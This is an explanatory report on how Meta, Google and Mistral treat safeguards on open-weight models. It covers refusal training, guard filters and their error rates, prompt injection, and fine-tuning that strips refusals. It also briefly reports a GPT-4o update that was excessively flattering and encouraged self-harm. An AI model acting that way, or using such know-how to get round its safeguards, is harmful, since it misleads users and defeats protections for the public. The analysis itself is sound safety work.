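# What open-weight AI developers say about safeguards being removed after release

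## Why safeguards do not stay on a downloaded model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds to input. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot all release models this way. Such releases often leave out the training data and the full code, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source". A hosted model, by contrast, stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests.

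A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model and others are added around it, and someone who downloads the model gets only the built-in ones.

The inner kind comes from training. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large body of writing. This phase, called pre-training, produces a base model that knows a great deal but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and, through refusal training, turn down harmful requests. Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, but it leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a model that declines a question about poisons may still have the answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and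 colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

The outer kind of safeguard is the system-level filter, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break a policy. The filter is often itself a small AI model, called a guard model. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4. According to NVIDIA's developer page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it labels text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the content categories the text violates.

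### One request, hosted and downloaded

A well-protected hosted chatbot has several defences against a request for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The sender has an account, so the provider has some idea of who is asking and can limit how often they ask. A system-level filter checks the request before the model receives it. If the filter misses the request, perhaps because the sender has disguised it as homework, refusal training may still lead the model to decline. If the model starts to answer, another filter checks the output and can block it before it reaches the screen. The provider also keeps records, and after a run of similar attempts it may close the account or tighten the filters for everybody. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of one defence.

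The layers can differ greatly in strength, and users of the finished service cannot tell. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an OpenAI model in several configurations for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its tests for biological misuse included a set of requests about evading screening. With the full production safeguards, the model consistently refused these requests, but an early variant with the system-level filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, so the filters would have compensated for the early variant's failure to refuse. If OpenAI had published that variant's weights, anyone who downloaded them would have had the model without the filters.

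If the pathogen request goes to an open-weight model on the sender's own computer, there is no account, and no filter checks the request unless the sender, who is also the person running the model, has installed one. The model will probably still decline if it is the developer's conversational version and nobody has altered it, because the effects of refusal training are in the downloaded weights. But if some phrasing gets past the refusal, no other safeguard will block the answer. The sender can try a thousand phrasings overnight without the developer knowing.

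A company that downloads the model to build a product is the deployer, the party that runs the model. It can put back accounts, filters and records, so its customers use something close to a hosted service. The filters guard against misuse by customers, but they don't stop a deployer who wants the harmful answers. Much of the disagreement among developers comes from whether they have customers or deployers in mind.

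### How a model loses its safeguards

Safeguards can be removed in several different ways, some of which require almost no action. A deployer can avoid a system-level filter by not installing it. Some developers publish a guard model alongside the main one, but Casper and colleagues regard such external tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

Removing a model's refusals takes some work. Someone can fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples until it stops refusing, or edit the weights directly. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removal onerous. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users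 accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

Some downloadable models have no refusals to remove, because they are base models, which have not been through the later training in which a model learns to refuse. A base model is clumsier to use because it continues a text instead of answering a question. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page offers the current Gemma models in both pre-trained (base) form and instruction-tuned form, which is ready for conversation. Google also released the first Gemma in both forms, and *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on that model, says this was to encourage safety research and community innovation.

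The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is about highly motivated malicious actors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes enough resources and expertise to concentrate this risk among well-resourced actors. Both observations seem right about the first person to strip a given model, but they are less reassuring once that person shares the stripped copy, because anyone who downloads it needs only the means to run it.

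Safeguards can also be removed from closed models, because many providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on experiments by Qi and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Meta's downloadable Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper concludes that restricting open weights closes one route but does not fix the underlying weakness. This is fair as a claim about refusal training, since refusals seem to be shallow wherever the model runs. But a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer submits, keep its filters around the altered model, and shut the customer out, while a developer that has published its weights can do none of these things.

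### What the developer gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Others can retrain that copy, combine it with other models, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

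Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show that developers cannot patch copies of a model that others have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and take down the old one, which would make the old one harder to find, but it could not change the copies already on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says of open-weight models in general that there is no way to roll back all existing copies or ensure that they all receive a safety update.

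Monitoring is lost for the same reason, and so is the chance to trace a particular harm to a particular user. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made can also be lost, because a person running the model privately can leave out the watermark that a host could add as the output leaves its servers.

Developers concede most of this. Google wrote in 2024 that it "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent" and called the release irreversible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Meta says in its Llama 4 wording, reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and need additional guardrails as required. DeepSeek's risk policy of December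 2026 separates open-weight releases from hosted services because the guardrails on its servers do not come with the weights, according to 刘's article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

The companies agree on the facts but disagree about what a developer should do about them. Knowing what kind of document each statement comes from helps in following that disagreement.

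### Where developers state their positions, and whom the documents bind

A **model card** is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, limits and intended use to people who will download or study it. It reports what the developer did and found, and does not oblige the reader to do anything. OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its hosted products, but it chose the name "model card" for gpt-oss because others would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. A technical report serves much the same purpose at greater length. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) records that Google ran its safety tests without filters, so the results show deployers how the model behaves on its own.

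A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It is written for governments and the public, and it could bind only the company that wrote it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described such commitments as fundamentally voluntary. They gave the example of Meta, which had released the Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. The framework did not promise one. Safety frameworks have since become more closely tied to law. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put together a sample framework partly from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories of the code commit to adopting a framework, though signing is voluntary.

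A **use guide** is advice to deployers. Meta describes its *Developer Use Guide* as a source of best practices and considerations for building products responsibly, from fine-tuning to deployment. The advice is usually phrased with "should", as when Meta tells developers that they "should deploy appropriate system level safeguards". A deployer who ignores the advice breaks no promise unless another document makes it a condition.

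That other document would be the **licence**, which sets the terms on which anyone may use, change and redistribute the weights. Of the four, only the licence is meant to bind the downloader. Its restrictions vary widely. Google released the first Gemma under terms of use that prohibited a list of purposes. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence with no such list, and its *Gemma 4* announcement advertises "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". OpenAI also released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy.

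Even a strict licence works only against someone the developer can identify and hold to account. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. When Google made its admission about bad actors in 2024, it noted in the same sentence that its terms forbade what they might do. A licence can still matter a good deal to a company with customers and lawyers, but it does little to restrain anonymous people with a copy of the file, who are the main concern when safeguards are removed.

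### Four answers

Developers have given four main answers to the problem, and a single release can combine several of them. Many developers also compare a new model with those already released and judge it by the risk it adds. For example, in 2024 Google expected Gemma to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger systems were already accessible. This comparison can make a release look acceptable even where the answers below are weak, so it is best considered separately.

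| Answer | What the developer does | What has to hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's filters | Supplies guard models and advice, and leaves the deployer to run them | The deployer wants the filters and installs them |
| Tests of a misused copy | Retrains its own model for harm before release and measures how dangerous it becomes | The testers do at least as well as later attackers |
| Filtered training data | Removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Nobody can cheaply teach the model what it missed |
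| Withheld weights | Sets a level of danger above which it does not publish | The developer measures the danger correctly and keeps to its own limit |

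## Meta: safety belongs to the whole application, not the model alone

Meta has argued for deployer-run filters since July 2023, when it published a guide for people building on Llama 2. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), released with Llama 3 that April, bases the argument on a distinction between a model, which is a general-purpose technology, and a product, which has a defined use and reaches people through an interface. The product contains the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and whatever else the company building it has added. Risks can be reduced in each part, and Meta asks developers (meaning deployers, not Meta itself) to examine them all. Meta says this arrangement puts the developer in the "driver seat".

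Meta gives several reasons for not building all the protection into the model. A harmful answer in one product may be useful in another, so Meta tells deployers to write a content policy that suits their field, the laws of their region and the age of their users. It also learned from Llama 2 that some measures taken early in development can make a model perform worse and even less safe. It thinks product builders can handle some risks better later.

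Meta also considers one trade-off probably unavoidable. Any judgement about whether a request is acceptable will sometimes be wrong, so a model that refuses more bad requests will also refuse more good ones. Meta's example is a rule against helping with scams. A model following that rule might refuse to explain how a Ponzi scheme works, and a strict enough model might also refuse to tell people how to protect themselves from identity theft. A bank training its fraud team and a homework app for children would want different settings, and Meta doesn't know which of them is downloading the model.

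Deployers must therefore be free to loosen protections as well as tighten them. Meta writes openly about loosening them to let through more helpful content, even though more unwanted content gets through too, and it lets the deployer choose the setting. That is reasonable for the bank, but the same methods would work equally well for someone running a scam.

### From the Llama 2 guide to Llama 4

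The 2023 guide already recommended that deployers check the model's inputs and outputs, but Meta had no filter to offer them until it released the first Llama Guard that December. In April 2024 Meta paired Llama 3 with Llama Guard 2. It said it was beginning to give its open models the layered protection it was building into its own products. The "driver seat" passage is from the same edition.

Three months later, Meta revised its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) again for Llama 3.1. The guide kept the "driver seat" passage and added that Llama 3.1 implementations would come with a default safety configuration that deployers could customise. A default is stronger than advice because a deployer who changes nothing keeps the protection. But it only helps people who start from one of those implementations, and anyone can load the weights into other software.

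The July edition also gave deployers more responsibilities. Llama 3.1 could use outside tools, such as web search, and Meta made deployers responsible for connecting the model to the tools they chose. Meta had tuned the model for safety in eight languages. Companies could fine-tune it for others, but they had to make sure people could use it safely in those languages.

By the time it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta was calling the document the Developer Use Guide. It added advice on building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools, and released an updated Llama Guard. In the model card, Meta said that it had not designed Llama 4 for use in isolation, and that in managing risk it aimed to help developers build safe products, protect those developers against adversarial users, and give the wider community some protection against misuse. An adversarial user here is a customer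 who types hostile requests into a developer's product.

The fine-tuning advice in the 2024 editions also addresses this kind of attacker. Meta recommends training that makes a model harder to trick with clever prompts, and says fine-tuning in general "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". Its examples are products that summarise documents, answer questions or judge whether a review is favourable. The advice does not cover users who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Meta's current web page, *Developer use guide resources*, explains how to fine-tune a model for safety but also omits fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Meta recommends that people who start from a base model do the safety training themselves.

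The gap is understandable in a guide to good practice, which is for readers who want to follow it. Nobody retraining a model to help with crimes would consult one, and Meta puts its prohibitions in the licence and the use policy instead. The gap is harder to justify in model cards, because people also use those to judge whether a model was safe to publish, and they need to know what remains once the refusals are removed.

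### How Llama Guard checks a message

A deployer downloads Llama Guard separately and runs it beside the main model. When a user sends a message, the deployer's software holds it back and sends Llama Guard a prompt containing an instruction to assess the latest message, a list of hazard categories, and the conversation so far.

Thirteen of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems. Meta's list of them includes violent crimes, child sexual exploitation and "indiscriminate weapons" (chemical, biological, nuclear and the like), as well as defamation, privacy, elections and "specialized advice" on matters such as medicine and money. The fourteenth is abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run programs it has written.

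Llama Guard only returns its verdict, with a code for each category that an unsafe message violates. The surrounding software, which the deployer controls, has to act on the verdict, perhaps by showing the user a fixed refusal, recording the attempt or alerting staff. If the verdict is "safe", the software passes the message to the main model, then sends the model's answer to Llama Guard for a second check before the user sees it.

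Because the categories are lines of text in a prompt, a deployer can switch one off by leaving it out. A pharmacy might drop "specialized advice" so the filter doesn't block ordinary questions about doses. A deployer can also make the filter stricter or more lenient by changing the Llama Guard confidence score at which the software treats a message as unsafe. For larger changes, Meta supplies notebooks with example code for retraining Llama Guard on the deployer's own data.

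Meta reports error rates for Llama Guard 4 in the model's card. It measured them on an in-house test set, with Llama Guard checking a model's answers, and averaged the results across the 13 MLCommons categories.

| Material | Unsafe answers that Llama Guard 4 flagged | Safe answers that it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
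| Conversations with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Conversations with several images | 61% | 9% |

So the filter missed 31% of the unsafe answers in English and more than half in the other languages. False alarms may matter as much to a business. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers in English, 100 of them harmful. At these rates, Llama Guard would catch 69 of the harmful answers but also flag 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 17 would be correct. Everyday conversations may well be easier to judge than a test set, which would mean fewer false alarms. Still, a company that loses customers to mistaken refusals has a reason to switch categories off, even if it doesn't want to help anyone do harm.

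These figures look poor for a filter working alone, but Meta doesn't propose using it alone. If a model's refusal training fails on 5 of every 100 harmful requests in English, a filter that catches 69% of the resulting answers would let one or two through. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, since a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the refusal training has been removed but the filter is still running, 31 of the 100 answers would get through, and without the filter all 100 would.

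The middle case supports Meta's position, because a deployer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Llama Guard is a separate model with its own weights, so retraining the main model leaves it unchanged, and it can still catch harmful content when a well-meaning company makes this mistake.

### Prompt Guard and Code Shield

Meta offers two narrower tools alongside Llama Guard. Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier that checks for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions for the model in the text it receives. The attacker may type the instructions directly or hide them in a web page or email that the model later reads. Code Shield scans model-generated code for known types of security flaws.

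Meta's own tests suggest that deployers need something like Prompt Guard. The company trained Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model it released in August 2026, to resist prompt injection. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports that attacks still succeeded 28.4% of the time on a benchmark for AI agents, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Both tools protect a deployer and its customers from outsiders and from the model's own mistakes.

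### A company that wants the filter, and a user who does not

A pharmacy chain downloads a Llama model for its customer service. It installs Llama Guard, switches off the "specialized advice" category, and writes its own rules for questions about medicines. A customer then asks how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing. Llama Guard labels the message unsafe and gives the code for violent crimes. The pharmacy's software shows the customer a refusal and logs the message, and a member of staff later closes the account. If Llama Guard had missed the question, the model might have refused it. If the model had answered, a second check, on its output, might have caught the answer. The pharmacy could then add the missed question to the filter's training data.

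The customer then goes home, downloads the same Llama model, and runs it in a free program on an ordinary computer. The program doesn't call Llama Guard, because that is a separate download the customer has no reason to make. The only safeguard left is the model's refusal training, which the customer can try to get past or remove.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends or publishes them, and that the person running the model, or the company hosting it, decides who has access. Meta offers this as reassurance about privacy, which would be useful to a hospital with confidential records. The same privacy would keep Meta from finding out that someone was using the model to plan a poisoning.

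Some people use open-weight models through companies that host them, instead of running them at home. These companies can restore the safeguards of a hosted service, and Meta notes that they may impose their own terms. Someone without the hardware for a very large model will probably have to use one of these hosts, and will then be subject to whatever safeguards it has installed.

### The objection, and what Meta can say to it

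The objection to relying on the deployer is that someone who wants the harmful answer, as the poisoner does, can run the model without the filter. Even a version of Llama Guard that never made a mistake would not help, because it does nothing on a computer where nobody has installed it.

Several Meta documents contain parts of an answer. The most modest part is that the guides are about products, and that open models make products safer. In 2024 Meta wrote that developers using open models would have "more power" to ensure that what they build is safe. This is true of the pharmacy, which can retrain the model and its filter in ways that few hosted services would allow. But this argument doesn't address hostile users, because it covers only people who are building products for others.

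A broader reply is that publishing weights improves safety overall. Meta said in 2024 that unlocking the power of AI responsibly requires wide access and "collaboration on risk management". Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published when it released a much larger open model that October, described open releases as part of how safety work advances across the field. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that an API doesn't permit. But their findings reach users through new versions, and an attacker can keep using the old one.

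Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He also warns, as Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, that if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, or if AI itself does, everyone else will be worse off. His 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, argued more specifically that when AI is widely available, larger actors can keep smaller bad actors in check.

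This argument does address the hostile user. It accepts that such people will have the model and relies on everyone else having it too. How convincing that is depends on the kind of harm. In computer security, a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it, so wide access plausibly helps both sides. Defence against a biological weapon depends on vaccines, hospitals and stockpiles, which a better chatbot does not produce as fast as an attacker could do damage. The argument is also about whether to publish weights at all, so someone could accept it and still think that a filter left to the deployer does nothing to stop a hostile deployer.

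Meta's remaining reply is that the models it publishes are not dangerous enough for the missing filter to matter much. This is the only reply that would hold even if every downloader were hostile, and it depends on what each model can do. The whole-application argument cannot cover hostile downloaders, so for them Meta has to rely on its safety framework, which sets thresholds for catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological, and loss-of-control risks.

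### Meta's open models in late 2026

Meta no longer releases all its leading models openly. It still offers the Llama 3 and Llama 4 families for download, but some models in its newer Muse family are available only through Meta's own services.

| Model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Llama 4 families | Weights available under Meta's own Llama licences |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Hosted by Meta |
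| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters (August 2026) | Weights available under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, released as Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters (October 2026) | Weights available under the Muse Model License |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026) | Meta had not said at launch whether it would publish the weights |
| Muse Wonder | Proprietary |

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was silent about Muse Spark 1.3. Meta now publishes some models, including Muse Spark Open, but is keeping back the more advanced Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as reasons for withholding Muse Wonder. That decision is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is mainly the responsibility of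 whoever builds the application.

The Muse Glimmer card repeats Meta's earlier argument in softer words. Meta said it designed Llama 4 to be deployed inside a larger system. For Muse Glimmer, it "strongly" recommends that people deploy the model "not as an endpoint in itself" but inside such a system, with whatever guardrails suit the use. The card tells deployers to do their own safety testing and to have a person confirm any action that an agent cannot undo. It doesn't recommend a particular guard model, and it has an unfilled placeholder, "[link]", where the link to the usage policy should be.

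Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on a personal computer without a network connection, so many of the people who download it will have no larger system around it. But for common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested the model with input and output filters that it does not identify in the model card. Google ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters. Meta's tests show what a careful deployer can expect, but they give little idea of how the model behaves on a laptop with nothing else installed.

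The card says Meta trained the model for safety using examples of safe behaviour and a system of rewards and penalties. It also offers the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research", but does not warn that fine-tuning can remove the safety training or report any test of a copy retrained for harm.

Meta's assessment of dangerous capabilities is more useful on this point, because a model keeps its knowledge after its refusals are removed. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on a test of practical virology, between Qwen3.6-27B (33.7%) and Gemma 4 31B (43.5%). Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 48.0%. On questions about laboratory protocols, Muse Glimmer scored 80.2%, beating both models of its size and coming within two points of Kimi K3. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats,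 since people could already download models at least as capable. Meta did not separately assess cyber and loss-of-control risks. It inferred the same rating for both because Muse Glimmer is weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received that rating in both areas.

Muse Spark Open is a harder case. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a hosted model in April 2026, its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the model's chemical and biological capability likely to be high-risk before safeguards. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant, because of layered mitigations and deployment safeguards. Six months later, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a later model in the same series. Downloaded copies don't include the safeguards on Meta's servers, so something else had to make that release acceptable.

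In its announcement, Meta acknowledges that open weights "carry their own considerations" and says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training for that reason. This is a change from the earlier guides, where extra protection for an open model meant tools for the deployer. Meta also states that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, but the announcement does not make clear whether that finding depends on the model's capabilities or on the additional training. A finding based on capabilities would still hold if someone removed the model's refusals, while one based on the additional training would hold only until someone trained the model again.

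The model needs less hardware to run than its size suggests. Two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of it, and Meta promotes the freedom to run it at home. Retraining it would take much more equipment, but the software is free. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day Meta published the weights.

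## Google and Mistral: safety tools supplied alongside the weights

Google and Mistral also expect deployers to protect users of a downloaded model, and both supply tools to help. Google trains and tests each Gemma model against a list of prohibited content before publishing it, whereas Mistral started in 2023 with a model that had almost no safeguards. Mistral has since built more safeguards into the weights, while arguing that each customer should set its own rules.

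### Google's account of Gemma, from 2024 to 2026

Google admitted in 2024 that it could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the first Gemma. There was also a risk that well-meaning developers and their customers would run into toxic language, invented facts or leaked personal details. Google could not put filters around other people's copies of Gemma, so it filtered the training data, ran standard safety benchmarks and had testers try to provoke harmful answers. These measures protect better against accidental harm than against deliberate retraining, and Google acknowledged that open models still needed better protection against intentional misuse.

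When it released Gemma 2 later in 2024, Google reported tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could contribute to a catastrophe. The tests covered cyberattacks, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's ability to spread copies of itself. In its March 2025 report on Gemma 3, Google rated that model's knowledge of such weapons as low. Unlike a refusal rate, that rating would still hold for a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

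Casper and colleagues compared what leading open-weight developers disclosed about models released in 2025. The safeguard developers reported most often was careful selection of training data, which they described at least briefly for six of the ten models. Gemma 3's description was one to three sentences long, while Granite 3.3 had a whole section on the subject. Developers generally did not report tampering tests, in which someone alters a model to see whether its safeguards survive.

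Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July. The report does not mention that a release is irreversible, or that people can fine-tune the model for malicious purposes. Google may still hold its 2024 view of both points, but a deployer who reads only the newest report will not learn of them. Google does discuss misuse in general terms, writing that openness can spread the benefits of AI, that it must keep weighing this against the risk of malicious use, and that it will share models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks".

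Google also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage", without explaining how. It could investigate complaints and watch public sites where people post altered versions of Gemma, but it could not observe private copies.

The report's account of data filtering is still brief. In one sentence on pre-training, Google says it filtered the data to keep out benchmark answers, to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and to make the model less likely to recite memorised text. Elsewhere it adds that it removed certain personal information and other sensitive data, and that it dropped unsafe or toxic examples from the later training. Google does not state whether it removed material about weapons or hacking, and a filter for unsafe utterances could remove a lot of abusive text but leave in a virology textbook.

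### What Google tested when it switched off the filters

Google ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters but with the model's refusal training in place. The tests therefore reflect what happens when someone downloads the conversational version and runs it unmodified.

Google checked the model against five policies, which cover:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions that could cause real-world harm
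- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google found minimal violations for every size of model, whether the request contained only text or also an image. It found major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals. Google gives no figures for these results, although the same report has pages of scores for mathematics, coding and translation.

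If the results are right, they are reassuring for people who run Gemma at home without modifying it. They do not apply to a copy with its refusals removed, because Google measured how often the model broke company policies, and an altered copy would break them whenever its user asked. To judge how dangerous that copy is, a tester would need to know how useful its answers are. The report describes no test of such a copy. It states that Google upheld its Frontier Safety Framework, but gives no results from dangerous-capability tests.

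The policies also apply only to what Google calls its fine-tuned models, not to the base versions that it publishes alongside them.

Other companies have published some of the missing information. Meta reported Gemma 4 31B's score on practical virology in a comparison with its own Muse Glimmer. Mistral measured how often Gemma 4 31B refuses malicious requests about hacking. Neither company tested an altered copy of Gemma.

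Google could make a stronger case for Gemma 4 than it makes in the report. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters and is presumably less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts without releasing the weights. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades for AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, summarises Google's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google found that the model could give accurate and actionable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that its instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. If those tests revealed everything Gemini could do, Gemma 4 probably couldn't give such attackers significant help either, even with its refusals removed. Deployers have to assemble this argument themselves from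 documents about Gemini.

Google designed the Gemma models to run on people's own devices, but this means that many copies, like those of Muse Glimmer, will probably run without a filter. In compressed form, the 31-billion-parameter model takes up about 19 gigabytes of memory, and the smallest takes up 0.8, which is little enough for a phone. Smaller models are also cheaper to retrain.

### What ShieldGemma and the toolkit add

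Google offers ShieldGemma, its counterpart to Meta's Llama Guard, for deployers who want filters. According to Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page, the first version checks a model's text inputs and outputs. Google built it on Gemma 2 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so deployers can choose between a faster check and a larger model. Google built ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

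Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends placing the image checker either before a model that can interpret pictures, to screen what users upload, or after an image generator, to screen its output before anyone sees it. Google trained the checker on natural and synthetic images, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a method for generating difficult examples so that the training data would include more than obvious cases. In the tests reported there, the checker did better at applying Google's policies than LlavaGuard (another image checker), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the unmodified Gemma 3.

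As with Llama Guard, deployers can download the ShieldGemma weights, fine-tune them and run the filter on their own computers. Three of the Gemma 4 models also accept speech, which ShieldGemma cannot check until the deployer converts it to text.

Google introduced the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a wider collection of guidance and software, with the first Gemma. It helps a deployer write a content policy, tune a model to follow it, test the result and investigate why a prompt produces a bad answer. It also includes SynthID Text, which watermarks a model's writing by slightly changing how the model chooses words. In the Gemma 4 report, Google presents the toolkit's educational material and guidelines as a way to "mitigate malicious applications". Like Meta's guides, they can help only a deployer who wants to prevent misuse.

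### Mistral's model without moderation

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, along with a version that could follow instructions. In the model card, Mistral called this version a quick demonstration and warned that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The company said it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails, so that people could use it where outputs needed moderating.

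This statement was unusually frank. People who wanted uncensored answers had little to remove, and a company that wanted a cautious chatbot had to add safeguards itself.

Mistral suggested using a safety prompt, a short instruction that the deployer's software places before the conversation. It begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. In its paper on the model, Mistral reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests it was tested on with the prompt. The prompt slightly lowered the model's score on a general test of conversation. Mistral also hoped to avoid refusals of harmless questions. Asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, its model answered correctly, while Meta's Llama 2 refused.

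A safety prompt takes little effort to supply or adjust, but it is about the weakest safeguard a developer can offer. Someone running the model can remove it by deleting a few lines of text, without any retraining. Mistral also let customers of its own hosted service decide whether to switch the prompt on.

In November 2024 Mistral added a moderation service that sorts text into categories such as violence, self-harm, dangerous and criminal content, and personal information. It does much the same job as ShieldGemma, but Mistral launched it as an API, so deployers had to send text to Mistral's servers for checking. ShieldGemma would suit a bank or ministry better if it had downloaded a model to keep its data in-house.

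### Mistral Large 4 and the case for fewer refusals

Mistral's current flagship, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters and is especially good at computer security. When Mistral opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, it reported that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions. Large 4 also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then repairing real flaws in open-source software.

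Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading closed models, scored close to zero on that second test because they refused to do it. Mistral uses this to argue that refusals can be dangerous. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and the proof looks much like an attack. Attackers are finding ways round the closed models' refusals, so they may get more help than defenders who follow the rules.

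Mistral also warns that a customer of a hosted model could lose access during an emergency. The Future of Life Institute records that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. A security team with its own copy of Large 4 could have kept working through the suspension. Mistral wants such teams to do advanced security work "under their own policies", and it presents control over the model as the main reason to publish the weights.

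The argument about defenders is good, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the weights. Until it published the weights, Mistral gave selected security companies, vetted partners and state authorities access to Large 4 with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This let Mistral choose which defenders got a less restricted model. But Mistral could have ended the arrangement at any time, so defenders still risked losing access.

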